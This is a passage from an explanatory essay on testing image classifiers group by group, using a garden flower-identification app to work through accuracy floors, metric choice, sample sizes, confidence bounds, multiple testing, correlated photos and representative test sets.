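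Other methods can do better. In the study by Richards and colleagues, retraining a model's last layer on Dollar Street photos raised average accuracy to 77%. But faulty labels limit the accuracy any method can reach. If about 9% of Dollar Street's labels are doubtful, as the survey by Gustafson and colleagues implies, a model must classify nearly all the other photos correctly to reach a floor of 0.9.

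A team that can't reach its floor could reduce the number of categories, let the app answer "not sure", or delay the launch. It could also lower the floor, but a wrong label is just as harmful when the task is difficult. Mittelstadt and colleagues are right that no formula settles where to stop, but the calculations above can rule out some numbers and show what people disagree about.

### What counts as a right answer?

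A tester who sets a floor of 0.9 must also say what has to reach it. Suppose the classifier's accuracy in the woodland is exactly 0.9, and 100 photos from there show three of the many species the app knows.

| Species | Photos | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluebell | 80 | 78 | 0.975 |
| Wild garlic | 12 | 9 | 0.750 |
| Lily of the valley | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |

Suppose also that the right species is among the classifier's five best guesses for 98 of the photos. Whether the woodland passes then depends on the measure.

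| Measure | Calculation | Result | Floor of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain accuracy | 90 / 100 | 0.90 | Pass |
| Accuracy averaged over species | (0.975 + 0.750 + 0.375) / 3 | 0.70 | Fail |
| Top-5 accuracy | 98 / 100 | 0.98 | Pass |
| Share of lily of the valley recognised | 3 / 8 | 0.38 | Fail |

Plain accuracy measures how often the classifier is right for the average visitor, who mostly photographs bluebells. Averaging accuracy over species gives rare flowers as much weight as common ones, so the mix of species matters less, but here eight photos determine a third of the result. Top-5 accuracy suits an app that shows five pictures and lets the visitor choose. If the app shows only one name, top-5 accuracy gives credit for answers the visitor never sees.

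The classifier's recall for lily of the valley is the share of lily of the valley photos it recognises. The plant is poisonous, and foragers sometimes mistake its leaves for wild garlic. If visitors might make the same mistake, this recall matters more than anything else in the table.

Plain accuracy is least useful when the important class is rare. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that if fewer than 1% of people have a certain cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate. It would meet a minimum accuracy of 0.9 at every ordinary hospital but would never find a case.

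They recommend measures for different uses in a table. They recommend recall for cancer screening, where missed cases do most of the harm, and suggest precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, for police identification, where false matches do most of the harm. Overall accuracy is appropriate when all errors are about equally bad, such as when offering someone left- or right-handed scissors. Naming flowers for fun is closer to this case than to cancer screening.

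A minimum recall for each group needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms. Zietlow and colleagues note that a classifier that always answers "yes" has perfect recall in every group.

Which group is worst off can also depend on the type of error. A training method in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) therefore looks for the group whose ill patients get the lowest disease scores, which puts them most at risk of a missed diagnosis. It separately looks for the group whose healthy patients get the highest scores, which puts them most at risk of a false alarm. These may be different groups, so a hospital could do best on one type of error and worst on the other.

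### Does helping the worst group cost accuracy elsewhere?

Raising the worst group's accuracy sometimes lowers average accuracy, but often only slightly. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared ways of balancing the classes during training on two image collections and two text collections. One image collection, Waterbirds, shows birds against land or water backgrounds, so its groups resemble capture locations. Worst-group accuracy varied a lot between methods, while average accuracy hardly changed. The exception was discarding examples until the classes were equal in size, which lowered average accuracy because it left too little data.

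Zietlow and colleagues found a clearer trade-off. They generated synthetic face photos and added them to the training data for whichever group was doing worst on held-out photos. With four groups, defined by sex and by whether the face actually had the feature being classified, accuracy changed as follows (in per cent, averaged over 32 features).

| Training | Worst group | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
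| Ordinary | 61.7 | 87.4 |
| Synthetic photos for all groups | 61.8 | 87.3 |
| Synthetic photos for the worst group | 68.1 | 85.8 |

The worst group's accuracy rose by 6.3 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6. In a test with fewer training photos, where the groups were men and women, both accuracies rose slightly. The trade-off therefore depends on the groups as well as the method. Zietlow and colleagues recommend collecting more real photos for the worst group where possible.

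Studies that changed the mix of web data found similar results. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* reports that translated captions from many languages improved accuracy in every GeoDE region. Africa gained the most, at 5.5 points, followed by Europe. Wang and colleagues increased the combined share of seven rare languages in their training data from 0.8% to 7%. Their model became much better at matching images with text in those languages and slightly worse at matching them with text in common languages.

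Pouget and colleagues found the trade-off harder to avoid. Training on translated worldwide data improved accuracy on landmarks but reduced it on ImageNet. When they used English-only data for the last sixth of training, ImageNet accuracy recovered fully, to 70.3%, but landmark accuracy fell from 49.5% to 45.9%, erasing more than half of the earlier gain.

If the garden's classifier reached 0.90 in the glasshouse, it could lose about one percentage point in each of the other sections before overall accuracy fell. But the woodland is exactly at the floor and would fail after even a small loss, so the team would have to improve the glasshouse without lowering accuracy in the woodland.

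A larger model might achieve both, if the handhelds can run it. Brower-Sinning and colleagues' scenario limits the model to 512 MB of memory and 30% of the processor. They note that the people in charge may value running on cheap devices more than accuracy in all conditions. If the garden makes that choice, it should record that accuracy in the glasshouse is below the floor, so that visitors and staff know where not to trust the app.

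## How many photos does each group need for a trustworthy verdict?

With an accuracy floor of 0.9, about 30 independent photos are usually enough to show that a group is below the floor if the classifier's true accuracy there is 0.70, as it is in the glasshouse. Showing that a group is above the floor takes about 180 photos if its true accuracy is 0.95, and over 5,000 if it is 0.91. All these numbers rise if several photos come from the same visitor.

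### How luck affects the simple rule

Under the garden scenario's rule, a section passes if the classifier gets at least 90% of its test photos right. The test can produce a false pass, where a section passes even though the classifier's true accuracy there is below 90%, or a false fail, where a section fails even though the true accuracy is above 90%.

If the test photos are independent random draws from the photos visitors take in a group, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution. With n photos and a true accuracy of a,

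P(k errors) = C(n, k) × (1 − a)^k × a^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k photos out of n. With 30 photos, a group passes if the classifier makes at most three errors. At a true accuracy of 0.85, the chances of zero, one, two and three errors are 0.8%, 4.0%, 10.3% and 17.0%. They add up to 32%, so this group gets a false pass almost a third of the time.

The table shows the chance of passing the simple rule for other numbers of photos and other true accuracies.

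| Photos | Errors allowed | True accuracy 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3 | 12% | 32% | 65% | 94% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.6% | 10% | 58% | 99% |
| 300 | 30 | under 0.1% | 1% | 55% | over 99.9% |

With 300 photos, the rule separates a group at 0.85 from one at 0.95 very well. But a group exactly at the floor, such as the woodland, has close to a 50% chance of passing, and more photos only bring that chance closer to 50%.

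In small samples, rounding can also give groups with nearly the same number of photos quite different chances of passing. With 29 photos, three errors give an accuracy of 0.897, which fails, so the classifier can make at most two. With 30 photos, it can make three. The extra photo raises the chance of a false pass from 17% to 32% for a group with a true accuracy of 0.85, and the chance of a correct pass from 82% to 94% for a group with a true accuracy of 0.95.

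### Asking for evidence that a group is good enough

Under a stricter rule, a group passes only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its accuracy is at least 0.9. The bound is the true accuracy at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. It is 0.76 for a group with 27 right answers out of 30 and 0.87 for a group with 270 out of 300, so neither group passes, even though both have an observed accuracy of 0.9.

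The number of photos the strict rule needs depends on how often a group exactly at the floor would do equally well by luck. The chance that such a group gets all n photos right is 0.9^n. That is 5.2% for 28 photos and 4.7% for 29, so the smallest sample that can pass is 29 photos with no errors. The table below gives the same calculation for larger numbers of errors.

| Errors allowed | Photos needed | Observed accuracy | Chance of passing at a true accuracy of 0.95 |
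| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 1.000 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 0.978 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 0.967 | 41% |
| 3 | 76 | 0.961 | 47% |
| 5 | 103 | 0.951 | 59% |
| 11 | 179 | 0.939 | 81% |

In every row, a group at or below the floor has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The number of photos needed depends on how the tester calculates the bound. *meval*, a toolbox for checking medical-image models group by group (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses the Wilson interval, a common approximation. A one-sided Wilson bound would pass a group after 25 photos without an error, although a group exactly at the floor would get that result 7% of the time. The simplest textbook formula is far worse. It subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, which is zero when there are no errors, so five right answers out of five would pass. Many programs report two-sided 95% intervals, whose lower end is a one-sided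 97.5% bound. With an exact 97.5% bound, a group needs 36 photos without an error to pass.

A tester can use the same reasoning in reverse to show that a group is below the floor. With 30 photos, seven or more errors would occur less than 5% of the time in a group exactly at the floor. This gives three possible verdicts:

- no errors: the group passes
- one to six errors: undecided
- seven or more errors: the group fails.

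The glasshouse, at 0.70, would fail 84% of the time. A group at 0.95 would pass 21% of the time and otherwise almost always be undecided. Thirty photos are therefore useful for spotting very poor performance, but they would leave many good groups undecided. Reporting all undecided groups as failures would be misleading, and reporting them as passes would bring back the simple rule's problem.

### What that evidence costs

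A test's power is the chance that it detects what it is meant to detect, which here is the chance that a group above the floor passes. A group with a true accuracy of 0.95 needs 179 photos for an 80% chance of passing. Adding six more photos lowers that chance to 78%, because the limit stays at eleven errors while there are more photos to misclassify.

For other accuracies, a good approximation is

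n ≈ [(1.645 × √(f(1 − f)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − f)]²,

where f is the floor and a the true accuracy. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false passes and 0.842 from the 80% power. What matters most is the distance between a and f. Halving it roughly quadruples the number of photos.

| True accuracy | Photos for an 80% chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 179 |
| 0.93 | about 550 |
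| 0.92 | about 1,300 |
| 0.91 | about 5,400 |

"Strong", the hypothetical classifier that met the floor in every section, has an accuracy of 0.91 in the glasshouse. To have a good chance of proving that it passes there, the garden would need about 5,400 glasshouse photos. Only one in twenty visitor photos comes from the glasshouse, so the garden would have to wait for more than 100,000 visitor photos. Improving the classifier's glasshouse accuracy to 0.98 might be easier, and the garden would then need only 61 glasshouse photos.

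In practice, the strict rule with a floor of 0.9 and fewer than 200 photos per group requires a true accuracy of about 0.95. The people negotiating the floor should know this. It would help if they agreed on both the lowest accuracy they can accept and a higher one at which they want a group to have a good chance of passing. They might also accept a 10% chance of a false pass, which reduces the smallest sample from 29 photos to 22. That seems reasonable for a flower app, but less so for X-rays.

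Testers also have to fix the number of photos in advance. Suppose a tester takes 29 photos, finds an error, continues to 46, finds another and continues to 61. Each stage follows the table above, but the tester gets three chances. A group exactly at the floor would pass at one of the stages 9% of the time, almost twice the intended limit. Sequential statistical plans let testers check the results repeatedly, but they use stricter limits at each stage.

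Studies of medical images need samples of a similar size. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared methods for calculating confidence intervals across many tasks. In a typical case, about 1,000 images gave an interval 0.05 wide for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. For plain accuracy near 0.9, the binomial formula gives an interval of the same width with about 550 images. In the typical case, the intervals for balanced accuracy needed about 50 images before they contained the true value at least 92.5% of the time, so intervals from smaller samples are unreliable.

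### Clearing every group, or finding the bad ones

A good classifier is less likely to pass when there are more groups. A group with a true accuracy of 0.95 and 30 photos passes the simple rule 94% of the time. If there are ten such groups and their results are independent, all ten pass only 0.94^10, or about 53%, of the time. Under the strict rule with 179 photos each, all ten would pass about 12% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 370 photos per group. A garden with four sections would need about 300 per section for the same chance.

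A tester who wants to show that every group is above the floor doesn't need a correction for running many tests, such as the Bonferroni correction that Ramaswamy and colleagues applied to GeoDE. Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for products that must meet several standards at once, such as upholstery fabric, which has to be strong, keep its colour and resist fire.

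Suppose the glasshouse is below the floor. The garden can pass only if the glasshouse passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring other sections to pass as well can only lower the chance, even if the sections' results are correlated. The overall risk of wrongly passing a classifier comes closest to 5% when one group is just below the floor and all the others are so good that they always pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Applying a Bonferroni correction to ten groups anyway would raise the number of error-free photos needed per group from 29 to 51 and reject even more good classifiers.

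A tester looking for failing groups does need a correction. Suppose ten groups are exactly at the floor, with 30 photos each, and the tester flags any group with seven or more errors. Each group has a 2.6% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is 23%. A Bonferroni correction for ten groups raises the threshold to nine errors. This reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 2%, but it also reduces the chance of flagging the glasshouse from 84% to 57%.

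*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) follows this approach, comparing each subgroup of patients with all the others and applying a Bonferroni correction. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni version, which starts with the strongest result and relaxes the requirement for each later one. This version flags every group that the plain correction flags and sometimes more.

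How cautious a search should be depends on what happens to the groups it flags. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where a false accusation does serious harm, from screening for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse. Tang, Xie and Zhu simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 records each. To limit the share of flags that were false, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni.

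When every group was exactly at the limit, the certification test flagged at least one group in 5% of the audits, and the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%. When half the groups were moderately over the limit, screening found 58% of those groups and certification found only 19%. But 16% of the groups that screening flagged were false alarms, compared with 4% for certification. Each setting had only 100 simulated audits, so these figures are rough, but the differences are too large to be noise.

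The garden could use screening to decide where to collect more photos. But neither kind of search can show that the classifier does well enough on the remaining groups. Both treat a group as acceptable until there is evidence against it, so a group with five photos will almost never be flagged.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

MLTE's requirement for blurry photos shows how easily a lack of evidence can count as a pass. The classifier should recognise blurry photos as often as sharp ones, and Brower-Sinning and colleagues check this with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test at a significance level of 0.05. Because each answer is either right or wrong, this amounts to comparing two accuracies. Presumably the classifier passes unless the difference is significant.

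Suppose a classifier gets 28 of 30 sharp photos right and 24 of 30 blurry ones. The p-value is about 0.13, so the difference isn't significant and the classifier passes. But its observed accuracy dropped by 13 points, and a 95% interval for the true drop runs from about −4 to 30 points, which is compatible with no harm from blur or with enough to ruin the app. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), a statistics note in the medical journal *BMJ*, calls misreading non-significant results a far greater problem than treating every significant result as important.

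Such a rule also rewards small tests. A developer can raise the chance of passing by using fewer photos, while one who tests 10,000 sharp and 10,000 blurry photos will probably fail over a harmless drop of one point. A better requirement would set the largest acceptable drop, for instance 5 points, and pass the classifier only if the upper confidence bound on the drop is below that limit. If the true accuracy were 0.95 on both kinds of photo, testing about 235 of each would give an 80% chance of passing.

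The rank-sum test also ignores the pairing between photos. Brower-Sinning and colleagues create the blurry photos by blurring existing ones, so a tester can compare the two versions of each photo. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 0.95 on 300 sharp photos, and blurring them makes 12 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. Accuracy on the blurry versions is then 0.917. Treating the two sets as separate samples gives a p-value of 0.10, while a paired test, which compares the 12 photos with the 2, gives 0.013.

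Showing that two groups differ can take more photos than checking one group against a minimum accuracy, because both groups' accuracies are uncertain. A tester needs about 435 photos from each group to detect a difference between true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 with 80% power. For clinical risk models, *KAISEN* (2026) estimates that detecting a 5-point gap in error rates takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 groups in its benchmark was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

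The figure of 8,000 is doubtful. In *KAISEN*'s simulation, 8,000 patients gave a power of only 73%. Yet the same table lists 1.6 points as the smallest gap detectable with that many patients, which would make a 5-point gap easy to find. The two calculations probably count patients differently; for example, one may include only those who had the illness. Either way, finding no significant gap in a group of 30 patients is very weak evidence that no gap exists.

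In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test whether a model gives a group favourable decisions as often as it gives them to everyone else. They choose the method based on the amount of data, by counting the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior assumption about the rates and updates it with the data.

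They also work out when a group is too small for any result to be significant, and call this the "no-power" zone. If 90% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can detect that it is worse off, even if every member gets an unfavourable decision. Similarly, under the strict accuracy rule, a group with fewer than 29 photos can't pass even if the classifier gets every photo right. A Bayesian version that starts by treating all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs almost as many, with 28 photos without an error giving 95% confidence.

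In a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that comparing raw gaps with a fixed limit causes false alarms in small groups and misses gaps in large ones. The argument about small groups is convincing. In one small group from COMPAS, a data set used to predict reoffending, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged a violation in about half of 20 random splits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same answer every time.

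The argument about large groups is weaker, because a gap can be real and still too small to matter. In one large group from a data set on incomes, the size-adaptive test found a violation although the gap was under 10 points. The fixed limit "missed" something there only if a gap of that size is unacceptable, and testing for any difference at all doesn't show whether it is.

Tang and colleagues deal with this by testing whether a gap exceeds a stated tolerance. In the COMPAS data, they compared how often a high-risk label proved correct for African-American and white defendants. The lower 90% confidence bound on the difference was 2.5 points, so they could certify a violation with a tolerance of 1 point but not with a tolerance of 3. An accuracy floor works similarly, since the people who set it have already decided what is acceptable.

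### Several photos from one visitor

The photo counts so far apply only if each photo's result is independent of the others. Results for photos from the same visitor often aren't, because the photos may show the same plant in the same light through the same smeared lens. In an extreme case, the classifier gets either all of a visitor's photos right or all of them wrong. If three visitors take ten glasshouse photos each, those 30 photos then provide only three independent results. Even with a true accuracy of 0.70, the classifier would get all 30 right 34% of the time (0.7³), compared with about 1 time in 44,000 if the results were independent.

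Real cases usually lie somewhere in between. Write r for the correlation between the results of two photos by the same visitor, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 in the extreme case. Suppose every visitor takes m photos, and write v for the variance of a single photo's result. The variance of a visitor's average is then

[m × v + m(m − 1) × r × v] / m² = (v / m) × [1 + (m − 1) × r].

The first term on the left comes from the m photos themselves and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of photos. If the photos were independent, the variance would be v / m. The factor by which correlation increases it is the design effect:

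design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

Dividing the number of photos by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent photos that would be equally informative. The table shows what the effective sample size would be in the garden if r were 0.2.

| Visitors | Photos from each | Total photos | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 1 | 180 | 1.0 | 180 |
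| 90 | 2 | 180 | 1.2 | 150 |
| 18 | 10 | 180 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 18 | 100 | 1,800 | 20.8 | 87 |

Asking the same 18 visitors for ten times as many photos barely helps, because the effective sample size always stays below the number of visitors divided by r (90 in this case). To match 179 independent photos with ten photos per visitor, the garden would need about 500 photos from 50 visitors.

The same limit applies to households, cameras and hospitals. The version of Dollar Street that Goyal and colleagues analysed has only three high-income African homes. Even with a correlation of 0.1, photos from those three homes would be worth fewer than 30 independent ones, however many were taken. A tester who wants a verdict on rural clinics in general needs X-rays from many clinics, because thousands from only two would mostly show how the classifier performs at those two.

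The tester rarely knows r in advance. A pilot test can estimate it, but the estimate will be poor if the pilot has few visitors. If some visitors take many more photos than others, the effective sample size is usually smaller than the formula gives.

The simplest solution is to use one randomly chosen photo per visitor, which makes the binomial tables apply again. Sutariya and Petersen kept one recording per patient in their chest X-ray study, though mainly to reduce labelling errors. A tester who wants to use all the photos can calculate the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the test data, with repeats, and measuring how much the accuracy varies. The tester should draw visitors rather than single photos, and include all of each visitor's photos. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, did this for hospital records. They had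 planned to draw from the 19,938 hospital stays, but drew from the 13,998 patients instead.

Having the same photographers in the training and test sets can make accuracy look too high, no matter how many visitors contribute photos. This problem is separate from correlation within the test set.

### When a verdict depends on a few photos

If the classifier gets 270 of 300 woodland photos right, the group passes the simple rule. With one more error, its accuracy is 0.897 and it fails. One error can also change the result under the strict rule, where a group of 179 photos passes with eleven errors but not with twelve.

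A classifier's answers can change even if nobody retrains it or replaces a photo, because different processors and settings round numbers differently. Zhang and Chu measured how much this affects fairness tests. They used two language models and several simpler models, but no image classifiers, to make decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. They changed the numerical settings while keeping each model, its records and its decision threshold fixed.

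Small changes in rounding changed few decisions and, in the main tests, no verdicts. For example, one common setting changed 41 of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on one processor and 39 on another. Settings that store or process numbers with much less precision, which developers use to make models faster or smaller, changed more decisions and some verdicts.

Low-precision settings mostly changed verdicts that the data hadn't settled. For the smaller language model and two of the simpler models, they changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95% interval contained the limit, and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu chose this comparison after seeing the results. For the larger language model, they fixed the rule in advance, and 2 of the 5 verdicts whose interval contained the limit changed, compared with none of the other 15. In a further test with a different decision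 threshold, however, a verdict changed even though its interval excluded the limit. A wide margin from the limit therefore protects well against such changes but doesn't rule them out.

One of the changed verdicts depended on how many people the model selected. In the employment task, the larger model first failed because the shares of men and women it selected differed by 5.7 points, above the limit of 5. In a low-precision format, the difference fell to 4.2 points and the model passed, but it also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made it select as many people as before, the difference was 5.4 points and it failed again.

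If the garden's developers have to compress their classifier to fit it on cheap handhelds, they should test the compressed version on those handhelds, because its results may differ from the original's on a fast computer. They should also publish the numbers of photos and errors for each section, so the garden's staff can see how close each verdict was. For example, a section that passed with 11 errors in 179 photos would have failed with one more error.

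## What makes a test set representative of real use?

A test set represents real use if a tester can use it to estimate how often the classifier will be right on the photos people actually take. The surest way to build one is to draw photos at random from real use within each group. All the photo counts in the previous section assume this, so they don't apply if the garden's staff take the test photos themselves with good cameras.

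### One sentence, three readings

For the garden scenario, Brower-Sinning and colleagues want flower photos grouped by section, in a quantity "representative of the garden section population they are taken from". "Population" could mean the photos that visitors take or the flowers in the beds. "Quantity" could mean the number of photos from each section or the number of each species within a section.

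Suppose the tester wants 1,000 photos. The shares of plants below are invented.

| Section | Share of visitors' photos | Share of plants | Test photos in proportion to use | Test photos in proportion to plants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rose garden | 0.50 | 0.10 | 500 | 100 |
| Meadow | 0.30 | 0.60 | 300 | 600 |
| Woodland | 0.15 | 0.25 | 150 | 250 |
| Glasshouse | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50 | 50 |

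Pooled accuracy would be about 0.924 if each section's share of the photos matched its share of use, and 0.913 if it matched its share of plants. But the accuracy floor applies to each section separately, so the number of photos from a section affects only how precisely the tester can estimate accuracy there.

The species mix within a section affects the accuracy. In the earlier woodland example, the classifier recognised 97.5% of bluebells, 75% of wild garlic and 37.5% of lily of the valley. If those are its true rates, the woodland's result depends on the mix the tester chooses.

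| Mix in the test set | Bluebell | Wild garlic | Lily of the valley | Woodland accuracy | Floor of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As visitors photograph them | 80% | 12% | 8% | 0.90 | Pass |
| As they grow | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.87 | Fail |
| Equal numbers | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.70 | Fail |

The requirement is about the photos that visitors submit to the classifier, so the test set should match the mix in those photos. A mix based on plant counts would suit an app that gardeners use to survey every bed.

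Test photos should also resemble visitors' photos in ways the sentence doesn't mention, such as how blurry they are. A random sample of visitors' photos would include blurry ones about as often as they occur in real use.

### Miniature, coverage and balance

"Representative" has several meanings. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) starts from a list of meanings that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller published in 1979, and reduces it to three concepts that a tester can measure. A sample can reflect the population by having the same proportions. It can cover the population by including examples of every relevant kind, in any proportions. Or it can consist of typical examples, such as the most average member of each group. Typical examples are little use for measuring accuracy, because they leave out the unusual photos on which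 classifiers often fail.

A balanced test set, with equal numbers of every kind, is one form of coverage. It can be a poor miniature, which two simple measures make visible. Write s_g for group g's share of the test set and w_g for its share of use. Then

distance from real use = ½ × Σ |s_g − w_g|

diversity = −Σ s_g × ln s_g.

The distance is the fraction of test photos that would have to come from a different group to match real use. The diversity measure is Shannon entropy, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use for coverage. Entropy is highest when all groups are the same size.

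| Test set of 1,000 photos | Distance from real use | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to use | 0 | 1.14 |
| 250 from each section | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| Rose garden only | 0.50 | 0 |

Both measures describe only the mix of sections. A test set could have a distance of 0 and still consist entirely of sunny photos.

When researchers call an image collection representative, they usually mean that it is varied. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. At the computer-vision conference, 84% of these papers appealed to coverage (including a wide range of cases) and 31% to miniature (matching the proportions of the population). At the more general conference, the figures were 61% and 14%. A paper could appeal to both. Between 6% and 9% of papers called their data representative without giving a reason.

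They also compared the two ideas by training simple models on census data to predict incomes in California. Each model was given about 31,000 people. One sample was a miniature by age, sex and race, and another favoured unusual people in order to cover the population evenly. The miniature produced almost the same prediction error as the full training data, which was five times as large. The coverage sample's error was 5% higher, but its predictions differed less between White and Native American people, by about a third on one measure.

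The smaller difference isn't necessarily an improvement, because that measure compares predicted incomes without allowing for real differences in income. A model could do better on it by predicting less accurately. A second measure, which allows for actual income, also improved. The experiment varied the training data and tested every model on a random sample of Californians, so it offers only indirect guidance on test sets.

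### Why random selection works

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the idea of a sample as a miniature of the population to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer. In 1895 he proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-planned sample could stand in for a full count, which some members thought dangerous. He later compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. If many handfuls from both barrels looked alike, he thought, one could study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one.

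Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match a population in every respect, because it would have to match every combination of characteristics too. With four sections, 50 species, four seasons and three kinds of light, the garden already has 2,400 combinations. A test set of 1,000 photos must leave out most of them.

Early statisticians disagreed about what to do instead. Some chose samples deliberately, matching them to the population on known characteristics and hoping they would also match on unknown ones. Chasalow and Levy retell a textbook example in which one estimates the average length of people's right arms by picking people whose left arms are close to the average. This works because the two lengths are highly correlated, but most characteristics are less closely related. A test set that matches the mix of species in real use could still differ from it in lighting.

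A random sample tends to match visitors' photos in light, blur and camera angle without the tester measuring any of them. Any single sample may still differ from the population by chance, but the tester can calculate how large such errors are likely to be. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman combined random sampling with deliberate grouping. This method, called stratified sampling, divides the population into known groups and samples at random within each. He used "representative" to describe the method rather than the sample. The tester can give some groups a higher chance of selection, as long as the tester knows those chances and corrects for them with weights.

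### The operational profile

To weight groups by real use, a tester has to know how often each one occurs. Software engineers call such a description an operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) build on it in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They define a classifier's unreliability as the chance that it mislabels the next random input:

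chance of a wrong label = Σ p_i × e_i,

where p_i is the chance that the next input is of kind i, and e_i is the classifier's error rate on that kind. With the garden's sections as the kinds of input, this is simply 1 minus the overall accuracy, or 0.076.

Zhao and colleagues divide inputs much more finely than by place. They treat each possible input as a point in space and cut the space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label. They estimate each cell's p_i from existing data and its e_i by testing random points inside it. Their worked example needs 62,500 cells for inputs with only two coordinates. A photo has thousands of pixels, and they acknowledge that scaling up is a problem.

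Another weakness is that, in cells without any data, the researchers treat the classifier's most common answer as the truth. A cell where the classifier is usually wrong would therefore look like one where it is usually right. The garden would have the same problem with a section that nobody had photographed and labelled.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set matches the operational profile. But developers often collect balanced data because they want the classifier to work on every category, or because they don't yet know how people will use it.

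A small pilot is often enough to estimate the weights. Suppose the garden records the section of 400 independent visitor photos and finds 20 from the glasshouse. The glasshouse's true share of use could then be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, which sounds hopelessly vague. But if the tester knew each section's accuracy exactly, the standard error that the pilot adds to overall accuracy would be

√[(Σ w_g × e_g² − e²) / n] = √(0.00294 / 400) = 0.0027,

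where e_g is the error rate in section g, e the overall error rate and n the size of the pilot. The 95% interval for overall accuracy would extend only about half a percentage point either way.

Zhao and colleagues' formula would give 0.0042 because it treats the shares as independent. But the shares must add up to 1, so overestimating one section's share means underestimating another's, and the errors partly cancel. Errors in the shares don't affect the accuracy floor.

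### Drawing the sample step by step

1. Define the target population, for example all photos that visitors take with the app in this garden over the next twelve months. Decide in advance whether it includes repeated shots of one flower and pictures with no flower in them.
2. List the photos that can be sampled and compare the list with the target population. The handhelds may have stored most photos but lost those that visitors deleted. If the app isn't in use yet, the garden can lend a trial version to randomly chosen visitors.
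3. Estimate each section's share of use from the app's logs or a pilot. A pilot should include weekdays and weekends, and different times of day.
4. Use random numbers to select photos within each section, ideally one per visitor. The first 200 photos of the day are not a random sample, since they all show morning light. Someone who can't see the classifier's answers should then label the photos, and should keep the blurry and awkward ones.
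5. Record how many visitors refused permission, how many photos lacked a location, and how many the labeller couldn't identify.
6. Repeat the estimates and draw new photos when use changes, such as after a replanting or the arrival of new handhelds.

How many photos to draw from each section is the subject of the next section.

The tester can use the records from step 5 to work out how far missing photos could change a result. Suppose the tester selects 400 photos from a section, but the visitors who took 100 of them refuse permission to use them. The classifier labels 276 of the other 300 correctly, an accuracy of 0.92. If its accuracy on the missing photos were below 0.84, accuracy on all 400 would be below 0.9. That could easily happen if visitors were more willing to share their better pictures. If only 10 photos were missing and accuracy on the rest were still 0.92, accuracy on all 400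 would stay above 0.9 unless the classifier got nearly all of those 10 wrong.

Refusals have long troubled statisticians. Chasalow and Levy describe how the US Department of Agriculture once relied on volunteer crop reporters, whom it valued because they judged their neighbours' harvests better than most farmers could. After problems with accuracy in the 1920s, it asked farmers to report only on their own farms. Accuracy then depended on whether those farmers were like the rest, so the department eventually turned to random sampling. But farmers selected at random could refuse to answer. A garden that asks its keenest members for photos avoids refusals, but those members probably photograph flowers better than most visitors do.

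Step 6 matters because overall accuracy can change even if the classifier doesn't. Suppose that in winter 60% of visitors' photos come from the glasshouse, 30% from the woodland, and 5% each from the rose garden and the meadow. With the same accuracy for each group, overall accuracy falls from 0.924 to 0.784. The species and the light would probably change too, so the garden would need new winter photos as well as new weights.

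### A balanced collection: GeoDE

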